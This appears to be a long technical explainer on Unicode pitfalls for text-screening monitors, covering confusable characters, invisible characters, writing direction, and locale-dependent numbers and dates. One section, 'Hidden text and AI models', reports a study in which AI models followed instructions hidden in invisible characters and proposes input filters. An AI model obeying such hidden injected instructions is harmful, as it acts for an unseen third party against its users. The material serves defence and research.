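Whisper Security's *Whisper visual-confusables (v1.0)* (2026) compares the fonts that browsers use in their address bars on Android, Apple and Windows devices. It lists 2,402 pairs of characters that are confusable on at least one of the three platforms, but only 400 of them, about one in six, are confusable on all three. A newspaper could use a smaller table of pairs if it controls the font on its site, but a mail service can't because it doesn't know which font the recipient will see.

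Březina (2026), in *A method for studying the contextual similarity of characters*, asked 1,721 participants to pick the odd one out from groups of three characters. The study covered 28 typefaces in Latin, Cyrillic and Devanagari. The answers varied with the typeface and with participants' design expertise and fluency in languages that use the script, and they were hard to predict from comparisons of two characters at a time. The results suggest that no single similarity score for a pair of characters will hold for all readers, though the study did not test whether people would misread whole words.

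### Forced transitivity and missing pairs

Skeletons also make confusability transitive. If X has the same skeleton as Y, and Y the same as Z, then X and Z match too, even if nobody would confuse them. The Turkish dotless "ı" and the ordinary "i" are easy to tell apart on their own, but they look the same with an acute accent, so the table treats them as equivalent everywhere. A monitor that compares skeletons therefore can't distinguish two Turkish words that differ only in the dot.

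The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that treating lookalikes as transitive, so that two characters match if both resemble a third, makes the test "overly inclusive" in some cases. Scoring the distance between characters would be more precise but would need better data and much more computation. With prototypes, a program can look up each character once and compare the results. Whisper Security avoids transitivity in its own data because it creates false pairs, but a monitor using that data can't reduce each word to one skeleton, so it has to check pairs individually.

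The table also misses some lookalikes. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo searched 23,317 characters across 230 fonts and found 793 Latin lookalikes missing from the table. Nearly half are vertical strokes from obscure scripts, so the number probably overstates the practical gap. Missing lookalikes between non-Latin scripts may matter more to services outside the Latin-script world. In *248 cross-script confusable pairs that no standard covers*, paultendo compared characters from 12 scripts and found 248 new pairs in which neither character was Latin.

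Some lookalikes don't fit the table's format. The Tamil letters "sha" and "sa" normally look quite different, but on some common platforms the word "shri" looks the same with either one. Because the table maps single characters, a mapping between these two letters would wrongly match them in all other words. The Consortium says the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention.

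### Changes between versions

Confusable data has no stability guarantee, unlike normalization. The Unicode Consortium may give a character a different prototype in a new version, so a service that stores skeletons must recompute them whenever it updates the data. Two systems can exchange skeletons only if they use the same version. If the newspaper computed the skeletons for its word list with last year's data and checks comments with this year's, a word in a comment could fail to match its own entry in the list.

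The table gets corrections. In January 2026, a working group of the Unicode Consortium listed entries to remove or correct because they were not in NFD. Before version 7.0 of the data, computing the skeleton of a skeleton could change it, which the standard now rules out.

### The 31 conflicts with NFKC

An operator who uses both NFKC and skeletons must handle 31 characters that the two methods convert differently. paultendo lists the long s, 16 forms of the capital I, seven of the digit 0 and seven of the digit 1. Most are styled mathematical characters. For example, NFKC converts a bold mathematical 1 to an ordinary 1, while confusables.txt converts it to a lowercase "l".

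The long s (ſ, U+017F) is an old form of the letter "s", common in eighteenth-century print. Confusables.txt maps it to "f", which it looks like, while NFKC maps it to "s", which it means. A monitor that lists "test" and "café" would need to check both mappings to catch "teſt" and "caſé", because confusables.txt turns the first into "teft" and NFKC turns the second into "casé".

| Word in the comment | Skeleton without NFKC | Result of NFKC |
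|---|---|---|
| teſt | teft | test |
| caſé | café | casé |

A monitor that uses only the skeleton misses "test", and one that applies NFKC first misses "café". paultendo recommends NFKC first and calls the conflicting entries harmless in that order, because the program never reaches them. That is right for a user name that the site stores and displays in NFKC form, since the name then appears with an ordinary "s". But a monitor usually passes on the original text, where the reader still sees something close to "café", so it needs to check both results.

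The capital I causes a similar problem even without styled characters. Its prototype is the small "l", because the two look alike in many fonts. Fraudsters have used "PayPaI", with a capital I at the end, to imitate PayPal. A monitor that uses only one order of case folding and skeleton computation will miss some matches. If it folds case first, "PayPaI" becomes "paypai" and no longer matches "paypal". If it computes the skeleton first, it finds the imitation but turns "INVOICE" into "lNVOlCE", which doesn't match "invoice" after folding.

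The two methods overlap considerably. Of 1,402 entries that map a single character to a Latin letter or digit in the Unicode 16.0 data, paultendo found that NFKC already handles 766. Removing those and the 31 conflicts leaves 605, including the Cyrillic "а". paultendo now distributes two tables, one for programs that apply NFKC first and a longer one for programs that don't. The Unicode Consortium's *Accumulated Feedback on PRI #540* (2026) includes a 22 February report of the 31 conflicts. Version 18.0.0 of UTS #39, from August, still applies NFD first when computing the skeleton.

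### Skeletons and the original text

The Unicode Consortium warns programmers not to display skeletons or use them as a form of normalization. The skeleton of "Invoice 11" is "lnvoice ll", because the capital I and the digit 1 both become a small "l". A monitor that passed on the skeleton in place of the original text would corrupt the invoice number. It would also turn Russian words into a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters.

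A skeleton may also be longer or shorter than the original text, so a monitor that redacts text has to match positions between the two, as it does with NFKC. *Class Confusables*, part of the documentation for the free text-processing library Apache OpenNLP, describes the skeleton as a form for matching only, partly because its length can differ from the original's.

Implementations can also differ. The formula in the Apache OpenNLP documentation includes both NFD conversions and the replacement by prototypes, but it omits the deletion of default-ignorable characters. A program that follows this formula may miss a lookalike word with an invisible character inside it. An operator can check for this with a harmless test word.

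### From names to running prose

In *250,000 confusable pairs. 102 that matter for domain names*, paultendo started with 249,976 pairs of lookalike characters from 12 scripts. Domain name rules exclude most of these characters or forbid the mixtures that would make them useful, which left 102 pairs at high confidence. Ordinary text, such as a comment, isn't subject to these rules, so a monitor may encounter any of the excluded pairs there.

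Prose also contains many legitimate strings that a test designed for names would flag. The whole-script test flags the English word "a" because it has a Cyrillic lookalike. The Russian words for "and", "about", "with" and "at" can each be a single letter (а, о, с and у, respectively), and all four letters have Latin lookalikes. One-letter words are unusual in domain names but appear in almost every paragraph of English or Russian.

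Ordinary text mixes scripts too. A Russian comment about an iPhone often has the product name in Latin letters. If a monitor applies the script test to the whole comment, the resolved script set is empty and the comment fails, but if it tests each word separately, every word passes. Testing by word is better, but it doesn't remove all the false alarms. The Unicode Consortium's examples of mixed names include "Teχ" and "HλLF-LIFE", which have Greek letters inside otherwise Latin words.

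Normalization can also create mixed-script text. Many people type "µm", for micrometres, with the micro sign (U+00B5), which Unicode classes as Common, so the abbreviation is single-script. NFKC replaces the micro sign with the Greek letter mu, which makes the abbreviation a mixture of Greek and Latin.

The restriction levels would also affect languages unequally. A string that mixes Latin with Japanese characters qualifies for level 3, one that mixes Latin with Devanagari qualifies for level 4, and one that mixes Latin with Cyrillic or Greek is at level 5. The distinction makes sense for names, because Cyrillic and Greek have many letters that look Latin. But a comment section that refused everything above level 4 would put a burden on Russian and Greek writers that Japanese and Hindi writers would not have.

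Styled letters are common in some kinds of writing and rare in others. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) examined a year of Instagram posts by 13 fashion brands, about 200,000 words and other tokens. NFKC would change 899 of these tokens, 765 of which came from a single brand, Forever21. That is about one token in 34 for Forever21 and about one in 1,300 for the other 12 brands combined. A monitor that flagged every styled word would mostly have flagged Forever21's posts. These figures don't include Cyrillic lookalikes, so they don't show how often those occur in ordinary posts.

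UTS #39 has looser rules for text that resembles prose. In an email address such as "Joey" <joe31834@gmail.com>, the part before the @ sign must meet a restriction level and contain only permitted characters, but the quoted name may contain mixed scripts, symbols and emoji.

### Flagging and blocking

These tests can help because some combinations are rare in honest writing. Few people would deliberately put one Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word. If the word also has the same skeleton as an entry on the monitor's list, the two facts together are much stronger evidence than either alone. The operator can narrow the match further with the Unicode Consortium's intentional.txt, which lists characters that a type designer would probably draw with identical shapes.

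Automatically blocking mixed-script words would also block honest writers, who sometimes type them by accident. On the standard Russian keyboard, the Cyrillic "с" is on the same key as the Latin "c". Someone who switches between the two layouts can leave the wrong letter in an English word without noticing. If the site then rejects the comment for containing a forbidden character, the writer will see nothing wrong with the word.

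A complete word in another script can also match a listed word by chance. The Russian word "сор" means litter, and its skeleton is the English word "cop". A monitor that lists "cop" and blocks every match would remove a Russian comment about litter in the street, even though the surrounding words show that it is Russian.

Mistakes do less harm with names, because someone refused one account name can usually choose another. Even so, the Unicode Consortium suggests that a suspicious character could lead to a "soft no", which the applicant can appeal by giving more information. When software looks up an existing name, the Consortium treats the result of the check as one of several factors in deciding whether to warn the user.

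Services that have no reviewers and need an automatic decision can still avoid penalizing a comment just for containing a lookalike character. If the skeleton of a mixed-script word matches "café", the monitor can treat the comment as if the writer had typed "café" normally. The newspaper would send it to the editor. A monitor that looks at context would judge the comment with the plain word in place, and would let through a harmless comment whose only unusual feature was a letter from another script.

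## Invisible characters and writing direction

A comment can spell "café" in ordinary Latin letters and still get past the newspaper's monitor if there is an invisible character between two of them. Deleting every invisible character before the search would expose the word, but it could also corrupt text in languages that need these characters to spell words correctly or display them in the right order.

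### Characters that normally show nothing

If a program has no font for a Hindi letter, it should draw a box or another stand-in to show the reader that something is there, but it should draw nothing for a default-ignorable character. Even software that fully supports such a character gives it no shape of its own, although the character may change how the characters around it look.

The Unicode Consortium gives the default-ignorable property to all variation selectors, almost all format characters (which control layout) and a few others. The property also covers some ranges of unassigned code points, so that current software will show nothing for format characters that a later version of Unicode may add there. A monitor should therefore take the list from Unicode's data files, because a list made by hand will probably miss some characters. An ordinary space is not default-ignorable, because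 it has a width.

The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the main standard, describes what most of these characters are for.

| Character | Code point | Legitimate purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width joiner | U+200D | Requests a closer connection between two characters, as in Sinhala and in combined emoji |
| Zero-width non-joiner | U+200C | Prevents such a connection, as in Persian |
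| Zero-width space | U+200B | Marks a word boundary in languages without visible spaces, such as Thai and Khmer |
| Word joiner | U+2060 | Prevents a line break |
| Soft hyphen | U+00AD | Marks a place where a word may break at the end of a line |
| Variation selectors | U+FE0F and others | Choose a form of the preceding character, such as the emoji style of "#" |
| Tag characters | U+E0020 to U+E007F | Spell out a code inside certain emoji, such as the flag of Scotland |
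| Direction controls | U+200E and 11 others | Help to order text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts |

Unicode added the tag characters to label the language of a text. It has since deprecated that use and one of the 97 characters, the language tag itself, but the other 96 remain valid in emoji.

Another invisible character, U+FEFF, can end up in a text by accident. At the start of a file it identifies the encoding, and programs that read the file should discard it. If someone joins two files without removing the second file's U+FEFF, the character ends up in the middle of the text, where it has an older meaning and prevents a line break.

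### How an invisible character breaks a match

A publisher may put a soft hyphen in the middle of "therapist" so the word breaks neatly in a narrow column. The soft hyphen is invisible unless the line breaks there. A reader who copies the word into a comment may copy the soft hyphen with it. The monitor then compares the fifth code point of its entry for the word, "a", with U+00AD and finds no match.

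The same thing happens if a comment contains "café" with a zero-width space after the "a".

| | Code points |
|---|---|
| Entry on the monitor's list | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 |
| Word in the comment | U+0063 U+0061 U+200B U+0066 U+00E9 |

None of the four normalization forms removes the zero-width space, because it has no decomposition. Skeletons and NFKC_Casefold do remove it.

The choice of invisible character matters if the monitor splits comments into words before it searches. A zero-width space inside "café" marks a word boundary, so the monitor gets two words, "ca" and "fé", and deleting the character afterwards won't rejoin them. A joiner has no effect on word boundaries, so the monitor gets one word with an extra code point.

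The order of deletion and normalization matters too. Suppose the comment stores "é" as an "e" and a separate accent, with a zero-width space between them. If the monitor converts the text to NFC first, the zero-width space keeps the two from combining. Deleting the space afterward leaves "e" and a separate accent, which still don't match U+00E9. The monitor has to normalize the text after deleting the space, even if it also normalized the text before.

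A zero-width space between a letter and its accent may not stay hidden. The Unicode Consortium warns that it can disrupt the display, for example by producing a dotted circle. Software doesn't have to accommodate invisible characters in every position.

### Deleting characters after the check

The Unicode Consortium described a related danger in the 2010 edition of its older security report. A gateway checks incoming text for the sensitive word "delete" and receives "deXlete", where X stands for a noncharacter, one of 66 code points that Unicode has permanently reserved for programs' internal use. The gateway finds no match and lets the text through. A later program silently drops the X, leaving "delete" inside the system.

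Under some versions of the standard before Unicode 5.2, a program could delete noncharacters without this counting as a change to the text's interpretation. Under the current rule, conformance clause C7, deleting anything the program can't interpret counts as a change. The Unicode Consortium also says that removing noncharacters from text received from outside can cause security problems.

A program that receives an unexpected noncharacter can instead report an error or replace it with U+FFFD, the replacement character, which many fonts draw as a question mark in a black diamond. The replacement character keeps the two halves of "delete" apart, and anyone reading the text can see that something is wrong.

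Sivonen (2018), of Mozilla, made a similar argument about ill-formed code units, fragments of damaged text that don't encode any character. Unicode 10.0 mentioned filtering them out, reporting an error and inserting U+FFFD as acceptable responses. Sivonen called filtering more dangerous than the other two.

A monitor can still delete invisible characters in a temporary copy that it uses only for matching. The danger comes when another program deletes them after the monitor has checked the text and before it reaches the reader. If the newspaper's database strips zero-width spaces from comments before publishing them, the monitor needs to check each comment as the database will publish it. An operator who doesn't know what later programs will delete can check each comment twice, once as it arrived and once with the invisible characters removed.

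### What blanket removal destroys

Persian uses the Arabic script, whose letters mostly join to their neighbours as in handwriting. A zero-width non-joiner keeps two letters apart. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, this changes the meaning of a Persian phrase.

| Persian text | Code points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| نامهای | U+0646 U+0627 U+0645 U+0647 U+0627 U+06CC | names of |
| نامه‌ای | U+0646 U+0627 U+0645 U+0647 U+200C U+0627 U+06CC | a letter (the kind that people post) |

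If a monitor removed the non-joiner and passed on the result, the reader would see "names of" instead of "a letter". The two spellings also look different, because the non-joiner changes the shape of the character before it.

Sinhala, one of Sri Lanka's languages, needs a zero-width joiner to write the country's name, ශ්‍රී ලංකා. This invisible character merges two consonants in the first word into a single shape. The Unicode Consortium says the name is still legible without the space between its words, but removing the joiner changes the first word into a form it calls unacceptable.

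Removing zero-width spaces from Thai text that uses them to mark word boundaries runs the words together, much as "not able" would become "notable" in English. The end of one word and the start of the next may then form a word on the monitor's list.

Removing invisible characters can cause false positives even when a monitor removes them only from a temporary copy. The Persian word for "update", به‌روز, contains a non-joiner, and without it the same letters spell the name Behrooz. If a company has an employee named Behrooz, a monitor that redacts employees' names and ignores non-joiners when it searches will also redact the word "update" in Persian messages.

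The Unicode Consortium's advice on this is not entirely consistent. Its implementation guidelines say that joiners and non-joiners "are not intended to represent semantic differences between strings", and that searches should ignore most format controls as a first approximation. The Consortium also tells programmers that a search should ordinarily filter out both characters, but warns against doing so blindly in the scripts of India and its neighbours, where they can be part of the spelling. Neither passage mentions that the non-joiner can change a word's meaning in Persian, as the examples in UTS #39 and UTS #55 show.

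No Unicode property lists exactly the characters that every search should ignore, because searches have different purposes. The Unicode Consortium points programmers to its collation algorithm, a method for sorting and comparing text. It ignores many invisible characters by default, and programmers can adjust it for a particular language.

### Where UTS #39 permits joiners

Since Unicode 15.0, the recommended character set for identifiers in UTS #39 has left out the zero-width joiner and non-joiner. A service can still allow them if it declares the change, but it should accept them only in three contexts where they are likely to make a visible difference, unless it documents other contexts.

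Two of these contexts involve a virama, a sign in many South Asian scripts that cancels a consonant's built-in vowel. The consonant can then combine with the next one to form a single shape called a conjunct.

| Context | Character | Where it may stand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Non-joiner | Between two letters that would otherwise join | Persian "a letter" |
| A2 | Non-joiner | After a letter and a virama, and before another letter | Malayalam "eyewitness" |
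| B | Joiner | After a letter and a virama, unless a dependent vowel sign comes next | Sinhala "Sri Lanka" |

The Unicode Consortium also writes each context as a regular expression. The one for A1 is:

/$LJ $T* ZWNJ $RJ/

Here $LJ is a letter that can join to the letter after it, $RJ is one that can join to the letter before it, and ZWNJ is the non-joiner. $T* stands for any number of marks, such as vowel signs, that don't interrupt the joining. "Café" with a joiner or non-joiner inside it fits none of the three contexts, because Latin letters don't join in this way and have no virama.

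These rules could also help the company that redacts names, although the Consortium didn't write them for that purpose. The company's monitor could delete a non-joiner from the temporary copy only where the context doesn't permit one.

| Text | Position of the non-joiner | Fits A1? | Result in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| به‌روز ("update") | Between heh and reh, which would otherwise join | Yes | Unchanged, so no match |
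| بهرو‌ز (looks like "Behrooz") | Between waw and zain, which never join | No | بهروز, which matches the name |

The case in the second row can happen by accident. Persian typists may have a key for the non-joiner. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), usually cited as UTS #55, describes a programmer who presses it where it has no effect. The monitor would find the name there and still leave the word "update" alone.

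The contexts reduce confusion but don't eliminate it. Tamil uses a joiner in only one case, but the general rules permit it in many other Tamil sequences, most of which look the same with or without it. The Unicode Consortium suggests that software could allow the joiner in that one case and refuse it elsewhere in Tamil. Malayalam is less extreme. The Consortium reported in 2010 that a non-joiner after a virama visibly changes roughly half of the possible consonant pairs.

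The rules are also too strict for ordinary messages. They are meant to cover modern customary usage, such as newspapers, street signs and company names, and they leave out teaching material that shows the joined form of a letter by itself. They don't cover emoji either. The emoji for a woman working at a computer consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, and it splits into two pictures if a program removes the joiner. A comment section that applied the three contexts would need an exception for valid emoji sequences.

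### Stored order and displayed order

Hebrew and Arabic appear on screen from right to left, although computers store them in reading order. If a line also contains Latin letters or numbers, the software uses the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, defined in Unicode Standard Annex #9, to decide where each stretch of text goes.

Most letters have a fixed direction, but many punctuation marks take theirs from the surrounding text, so a small edit can move whole words on the screen. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a web address with two Arabic words separated by a dot, followed by ".com". Adding the Latin letter "a" between the Arabic words makes them swap places.

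| Stored order | Displayed order, from left to right |
|---|---|
| First Arabic word, second Arabic word, com | Second Arabic word, first Arabic word, com |
| First Arabic word, a, second Arabic word, com | First Arabic word, a, second Arabic word, com |

In the first address, the Arabic words form one right-to-left stretch, so the first word appears to the right of the second. In the second address, the letter "a" splits that stretch in two, so the Arabic words appear in order from left to right. Neither address contains an invisible character.

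Writers use direction controls where the algorithm would otherwise produce the wrong order. Three of them, called marks, behave like invisible letters that have a direction. The other nine work in pairs, with one character opening a stretch of text and another closing it. If a monitor redacting part of a comment removes only the closing character, the opening one can affect the layout up to the end of the paragraph.

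Removing direction controls can reverse the meaning of a sentence. UTS #55 has an Arabic example that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google", with the two company names in Latin letters. A pair of direction controls makes the sentence run from right to left, so an Arabic reader starts with YouTube, at the right. Without the controls, software that lays out the line from left to right puts YouTube at the left and Google at the right. The reader still starts at the right and reads that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube.

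The words are stored in the same order in both cases, so a monitor that reads the stored text can ignore these two controls without misunderstanding the sentence. The monitor does harm only if it passes on the text without them.

Direction controls called overrides force letters to run in a particular direction whatever their script, so a word's displayed spelling can differ from its stored spelling. Deleting the override from a temporary copy doesn't recover the displayed spelling, because the letters remain in their stored order. The monitor has to work out the displayed order, as the full skeleton procedure does for right-to-left text.

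### Displaying source code

Direction matters more in source code than in most prose because a person may approve a program as it appears on screen, while the computer runs it in stored order. UTS #55 gives an example of a loop in the programming language Ada that appears to go through the Hebrew alphabet from its first letter, alef, to its last, tav. In stored order the range goes from tav to alef, which Ada treats as empty, so the loop never runs.

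That line contains no direction controls, so a tool that banned them would still display it misleadingly. The Unicode Consortium says tools should not prohibit these characters, and asks editors and review tools to display code according to its structure. Such a tool divides each line into atoms, pieces whose order matters to the programming language, such as a name, a number or the contents of a quotation. It lays out the atoms in one direction and applies the bidirectional algorithm only within each atom. In the Ada loop, tav then appears before alef, and a reviewer who knows the Hebrew alphabet can see that the range is backwards.

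Code also appears in emails and terminals, which don't take its structure into account. The Consortium therefore asks designers of programming languages to permit direction marks between atoms, and asks toolmakers to provide a program that removes unnecessary marks and inserts the right ones, so that programmers don't have to type them by hand.

UTS #55 also recommends an option that makes default-ignorable characters visible while keeping their normal effect on the text. If a text editor showed the two controls in the YouTube sentence but stopped applying them, it would display the false version. For a non-joiner, the Consortium suggests drawing a thin vertical bar over the text, which takes up no space and doesn't change the letters' shapes. The text editor should preferably omit the bar where the non-joiner is used correctly, as in the Persian word for "update", and show it where a non-joiner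 is out of place, as in an English word such as "Version". The newspaper could offer the same option to the editor who reviews flagged comments.

Editors and compilers (programs that translate code into a form a computer can run) can also differ on where a line ends. Many editors start a new line at U+2028, Unicode's line separator, but some programming languages don't treat it as a line ending. In the Consortium's example, a reviewer sees a comment on one line and a safety check on the next. The compiler treats both as a single comment, so the check never runs. UTS #55 calls for languages and editors to recognize the same line endings, and it prohibits editors from removing or ignoring unexpected ones.

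### Hidden text and AI models

An AI model may be able to read text that people can't see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, none among today's strongest, on trivia questions containing invisible instructions, and collected 8,308 answers. Depending on the model, they followed the hidden instruction in 0.1 to 16.9 per cent of cases without tools, and in 1.6 to 71.2 per cent when they could run Python code. The highest rates occurred only when the prompt also pointed out the hidden text. Without hints or tools, no model exceeded 1.1 per cent.

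Graves proposes removing tag characters and suspicious runs of zero-width characters before the text reaches the model, and flagging any code the model writes to decode invisible text. The filter should look for zero-width patterns that carry hidden messages, because removing every zero-width character could damage Indic scripts and emoji. Removing every tag character is broader than necessary, since it would also turn the flag of Scotland into a plain black flag. A filter could exempt the valid emoji sequences that Unicode lists.

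Such a filter also has to run before the monitor. If it runs between the monitor and the model, it can join the two halves of a forbidden word after the text has passed the monitor.

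## Numbers, dates and letter case across locales

"1.234" means one thousand two hundred thirty-four to a German reader and one point two three four to an English reader. As with the French and English readings of "1,234 kg", both are correct, and a monitor needs the locale to choose between them.

### Decimal marks and grouping separators

The decimal mark divides the whole part of a number from the fraction, and the grouping separator breaks up long numbers for readability. English uses the period for the first and the comma for the second, and German does the reverse. Babel, a Python library that formats text by locale, prints 1.2345 as "1.234" in US English and 12345 as "12.345" in German. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, notes that misinterpreting "123.456" makes a quantity wrong by a factor of 1,000.

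| Convention | One way to write 1234567.89 |
|---|---|
| English | 1,234,567.89 |
| German | 1.234.567,89 |
| French | 1 234 567,89 |
| Indian | 12,34,567.89 |
| Swiss German | 1’234’567.89 |

The Indian number system groups the last three digits together and the digits before them in twos. Suppose a monitor flags amounts above 100,000 rupees but searches for numbers using the English pattern, one to three digits followed by any number of three-digit groups. It splits "1,50,000", which means 150,000, into "1" and "50,000". Both are below the limit, so the monitor raises no flag.

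The spaces in the French number are usually no-break spaces (U+00A0 or the narrower U+202F), which keep a number from splitting across two lines. NFKC turns both into ordinary spaces, and a monitor that splits text at spaces then gets "1", "234" and "567,89". A parser that treats every space as a grouping separator makes the opposite error and joins separate numbers. The Unicode Consortium's *icu4j number parsing problems*, a design note on the Java version of ICU, describes a parser that did this whatever the programmer's settings. Localize, a library for the programming language Elixir, requires at least two digits in each group by default, so "3 4 5" remains three numbers. Its strict setting accepts "1 234 567" in French but rejects "1 23".

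The Swiss apostrophe may be straight (U+0027) or curly (U+2019), so a pattern needs to allow for both. Locale data also changes. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode ICU 78.3 and CLDR 48.2 released* (2026), the grouping separator for Swiss French became an apostrophe in March 2026, to match the other Swiss locales. A strict parser with older data may reject a number formatted by newer software.

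### A spending alert

Suppose a company's chat tool, written and tested in English, notifies the budget manager when anyone mentions an amount above 1,000 euros. An employee in Munich writes that some new chairs cost "1.500 €", meaning fifteen hundred euros. The tool's English parser converts the number to 1.5, which is below 1,000, so the tool doesn't notify the manager.

The table shows what happens to four German amounts if the English parser ignores commas, as many do.

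| Text | What the writer means | What the parser returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.500 € | 1,500 | 1.5 | False negative |
| 1.500,00 € | 1,500 | 1.5 | False negative |
| 999,99 € | 999.99 | 99,999 | False positive |
| 1500 € | 1,500 | 1,500 | Correct alert |

A strict English parser would reject "1.500,00" and "999,99", because English doesn't allow commas in those positions. It would still accept "1.500", which is a well-formed number in both languages.

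The currency can help show whether a period is a decimal point or a grouping separator. Euro prices rarely have three decimal places, so the period in "1.500 €" is probably a grouping separator. But petrol stations price fuel to a tenth of a cent, and an English message might give the price of a litre as "1.659 €". The Kuwaiti dinar divides into 1,000 parts, so "1.500 KWD" may well mean one and a half dinars.

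A safer rule for this company is to parse each amount under every convention its staff use and alert the manager if any reading is above the limit. The manager will sometimes get a false alert about the price of petrol, but can dismiss it quickly. The rule would be harder to justify in a monitor that blocked payments automatically.

### What CLDR supplies for parsing

In October, the Unicode Consortium's *CLDR 49 Release Note* (2026) announced that CLDR now stands for "Common Locale Data & Rules". The accompanying specification, UTS #35, explains how to use the data. For each locale, CLDR gives the decimal mark, the grouping separator, the group sizes, the usual digits, and the signs for minus and per cent. It can also give separate marks for money, because some locales punctuate prices differently from other numbers.

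CLDR also has formats that a simple search for digits would parse incorrectly. Compact formats shorten 12,000 to "12K" in English and "12 mille" in French, so the spending alert could take "12K €" for twelve euros. Accounting formats put negative amounts in parentheses, so a refund written as "($3.27)" can look like a charge.

Locale data is mainly for printing numbers. Reading them back is harder, because one character can have more than one role. In version 47 of UTS #35, the Unicode Consortium gives the examples of a period, which may be a decimal mark or part of a currency symbol such as "NA f.", and an "E", which may introduce an exponent or stand for the currency of Eswatini.

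The specification offers rules for lenient parsing, which extracts a number from whatever the user typed, where possible. The parser accepts decimal digits from any script and several characters as the decimal mark, but not the locale's grouping separator. It ignores most other characters, including grouping separators, and if there are two signs or two currency symbols, it uses the first. Under these rules, an English parser returns 99,999 for "999,99", as in the table above.

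The last rule is to show the user the parsed number, formatted for the locale, before using it. On a payment form, someone who types "1.500", meaning 1,500, and sees "€1.50" will notice the mistake. A monitor usually can't ask the writer to confirm the number, so it has to use the parser's guess, and the writer may benefit if that guess is wrong.

The Unicode Consortium's *number parsing*, another design note for ICU, describes a strict mode in which characters must match the locale's own exactly. The digits must all come from one set, either ASCII or the locale's native digits. A monitor can use a strict parser if it treats a failed parse as an unreadable amount. If it treats a failed parse as "no number found", strict parsing will produce more false negatives than lenient parsing.

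### Dates

The date 03/04/2026 means 4 March in the United States and 3 April in Britain. Suppose a British press office marks an announcement as confidential until 03/04/2026, and a monitor blocks any message that mentions the announcement before then. If the monitor reads the date in the American format, it stops blocking 30 days too soon.

In any year, 132 dates written as numbers can be read as a different valid date if the day and month are swapped. Both numbers are 12 or lower on 144 dates, but on 12 of those, such as 5 May, they are the same. A program that expects the wrong order will usually report an error for "25/04/2026", but a developer who tests only with 03/04/2026 will see a plausible result and may miss the mistake.

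The separator in a numeric date doesn't reliably show whether the day or the month comes first. CLDR 49 includes a trial feature that lets software change the separator but keep the order, turning 3-10-2031 into 3/10/2031. The release also fixes a format that could run a time zone into the hour after it. A Chinese date and time with the zone GMT-8 and the hour 17 came out as "2026/1/29 GMT-817时".

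The year may need converting too. Thailand commonly uses the Buddhist calendar, in which 2026 is the year 2569. A monitor that redacts birth dates but accepts only years from 1900 to 2026 would miss the birth date of a Thai customer born in 1987 who gave the year as 2530.

Programs that exchange dates in separate fields can avoid these problems by agreeing on one format, such as 2026-04-03, but a monitor that reads messages has to handle dates in whatever format people write them.

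### Digits in other scripts

A Hindi speaker may write 1500 as "१५००" and an Arabic speaker as "١٥٠٠". NFKC leaves these digits unchanged because they are not compatibility variants of the ASCII ones, but Unicode records a numeric value for each. According to Turnbull's (2013) summary of the rule in *Unicode minus sign in numeric conversions*, a program that recognizes a character as a digit must give it the correct value. The program doesn't have to recognize the character as a digit.

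Regular-expression engines make different choices here. Most use `\d` to mean "a digit", but they disagree about which characters that includes.

| Engine | What `\d` matches by default | Matches "१५००"? |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0 to 9 | No |
| Java | 0 to 9 | No |
| Go | 0 to 9 | No |
| Python 3, on text strings | Any Unicode decimal digit | Yes |
| .NET | Any Unicode decimal digit | Yes |
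| Rust's regex library | Any Unicode decimal digit | Yes |

A developer who copies a pattern containing `\d` from a Python program to a JavaScript one narrows what it matches, and gets no error message. A spending alert that uses the pattern in JavaScript finds no amount in "१५०० €", although an accounting program in Python can convert the same digits to 1500 with the standard `int` function. Developers can avoid this by writing `[0-9]` when they mean only ASCII digits, and by choosing the Unicode setting explicitly when they also want digits from other scripts.

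Neither choice covers every written number. The Chinese numeral 一千五百 also means 1500, but Unicode classes its characters as letters, so `\d` doesn't match them in any of these engines. Chinese also has a separate set of numerals for financial use, because someone could alter an amount written in ordinary numerals by adding strokes.

### The string that looks like 89

Digits from different scripts can look alike but have different values. In a 2014 draft of its older security report, UTR #36, the Unicode Consortium gives the example "৪୨", which looks like 89 but has the value 42. The report calls it a Bengali string, but the second digit's code point is from Oriya, the script of the Indian state of Odisha.

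| Character | Code point | Script | Looks like | Value | Zero of the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ৪ | U+09EA | Bengali | 8 | 4 | U+09E6 |
| ୨ | U+0B68 | Oriya | 9 | 2 | U+0B66 |

If this string appeared as a price, a clerk might approve 89 euros while the accounting program recorded 42. UTS #39 has a test for such mixtures:

1. Find each decimal digit in the string and look up its value.
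2. Subtract the value from the digit's code point. Each set of digits has consecutive code points, so the result is the code point of that set's zero.
3. Collect the different zeros. If there is more than one, the string mixes number systems.

Subtracting 4 from the code point of the Bengali digit four, U+09EA, gives the Bengali zero, U+09E6. Subtracting 2 from the code point of the Oriya digit two, U+0B68, gives the Oriya zero, U+0B66. The string fails the test because its digits give two different zeros.

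Like the script test for words, this test misses lookalikes written entirely in one script. The string "৪৪" looks like 88 and has the value 44, but it passes because both digits are Bengali. The older report therefore recommends that programmers look for digits from unexpected scripts as well as mixed ones. Bengali digits would be suspicious on an English invoice, for example, but not in a Bengali message.

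The test for mixed digits can also flag legitimate numbers. Unicode has one set of digits for Arabic and another for Persian and Urdu, and most of the digits look the same in both. Someone who edits a number on a phone with two keyboards could easily mix the two sets. The number would still have the value the writer intended, so a monitor should calculate that value even if it also flags the mixture.

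The Unicode Consortium designed the test for identifiers, and its sample program stops with an error on a fraction such as ½ or a raised digit such as ⁵. A monitor for ordinary messages has to handle those characters separately. It should also test each number on its own, since an Arabic message may well give a price in Arabic digits and a phone number in ASCII digits.

### Dotted and dotless i

Turkish has both a dotted and a dotless "i". The dotted "i" has a dotted capital, İ (U+0130), and the dotless "ı" (U+0131) has the plain capital I. Changing the case of an English word containing "i" under Turkish rules therefore changes its spelling.

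| Operation | English rules | Turkish rules |
|---|---|---|
| Convert INVOICE to lower case | invoice | ınvoıce |
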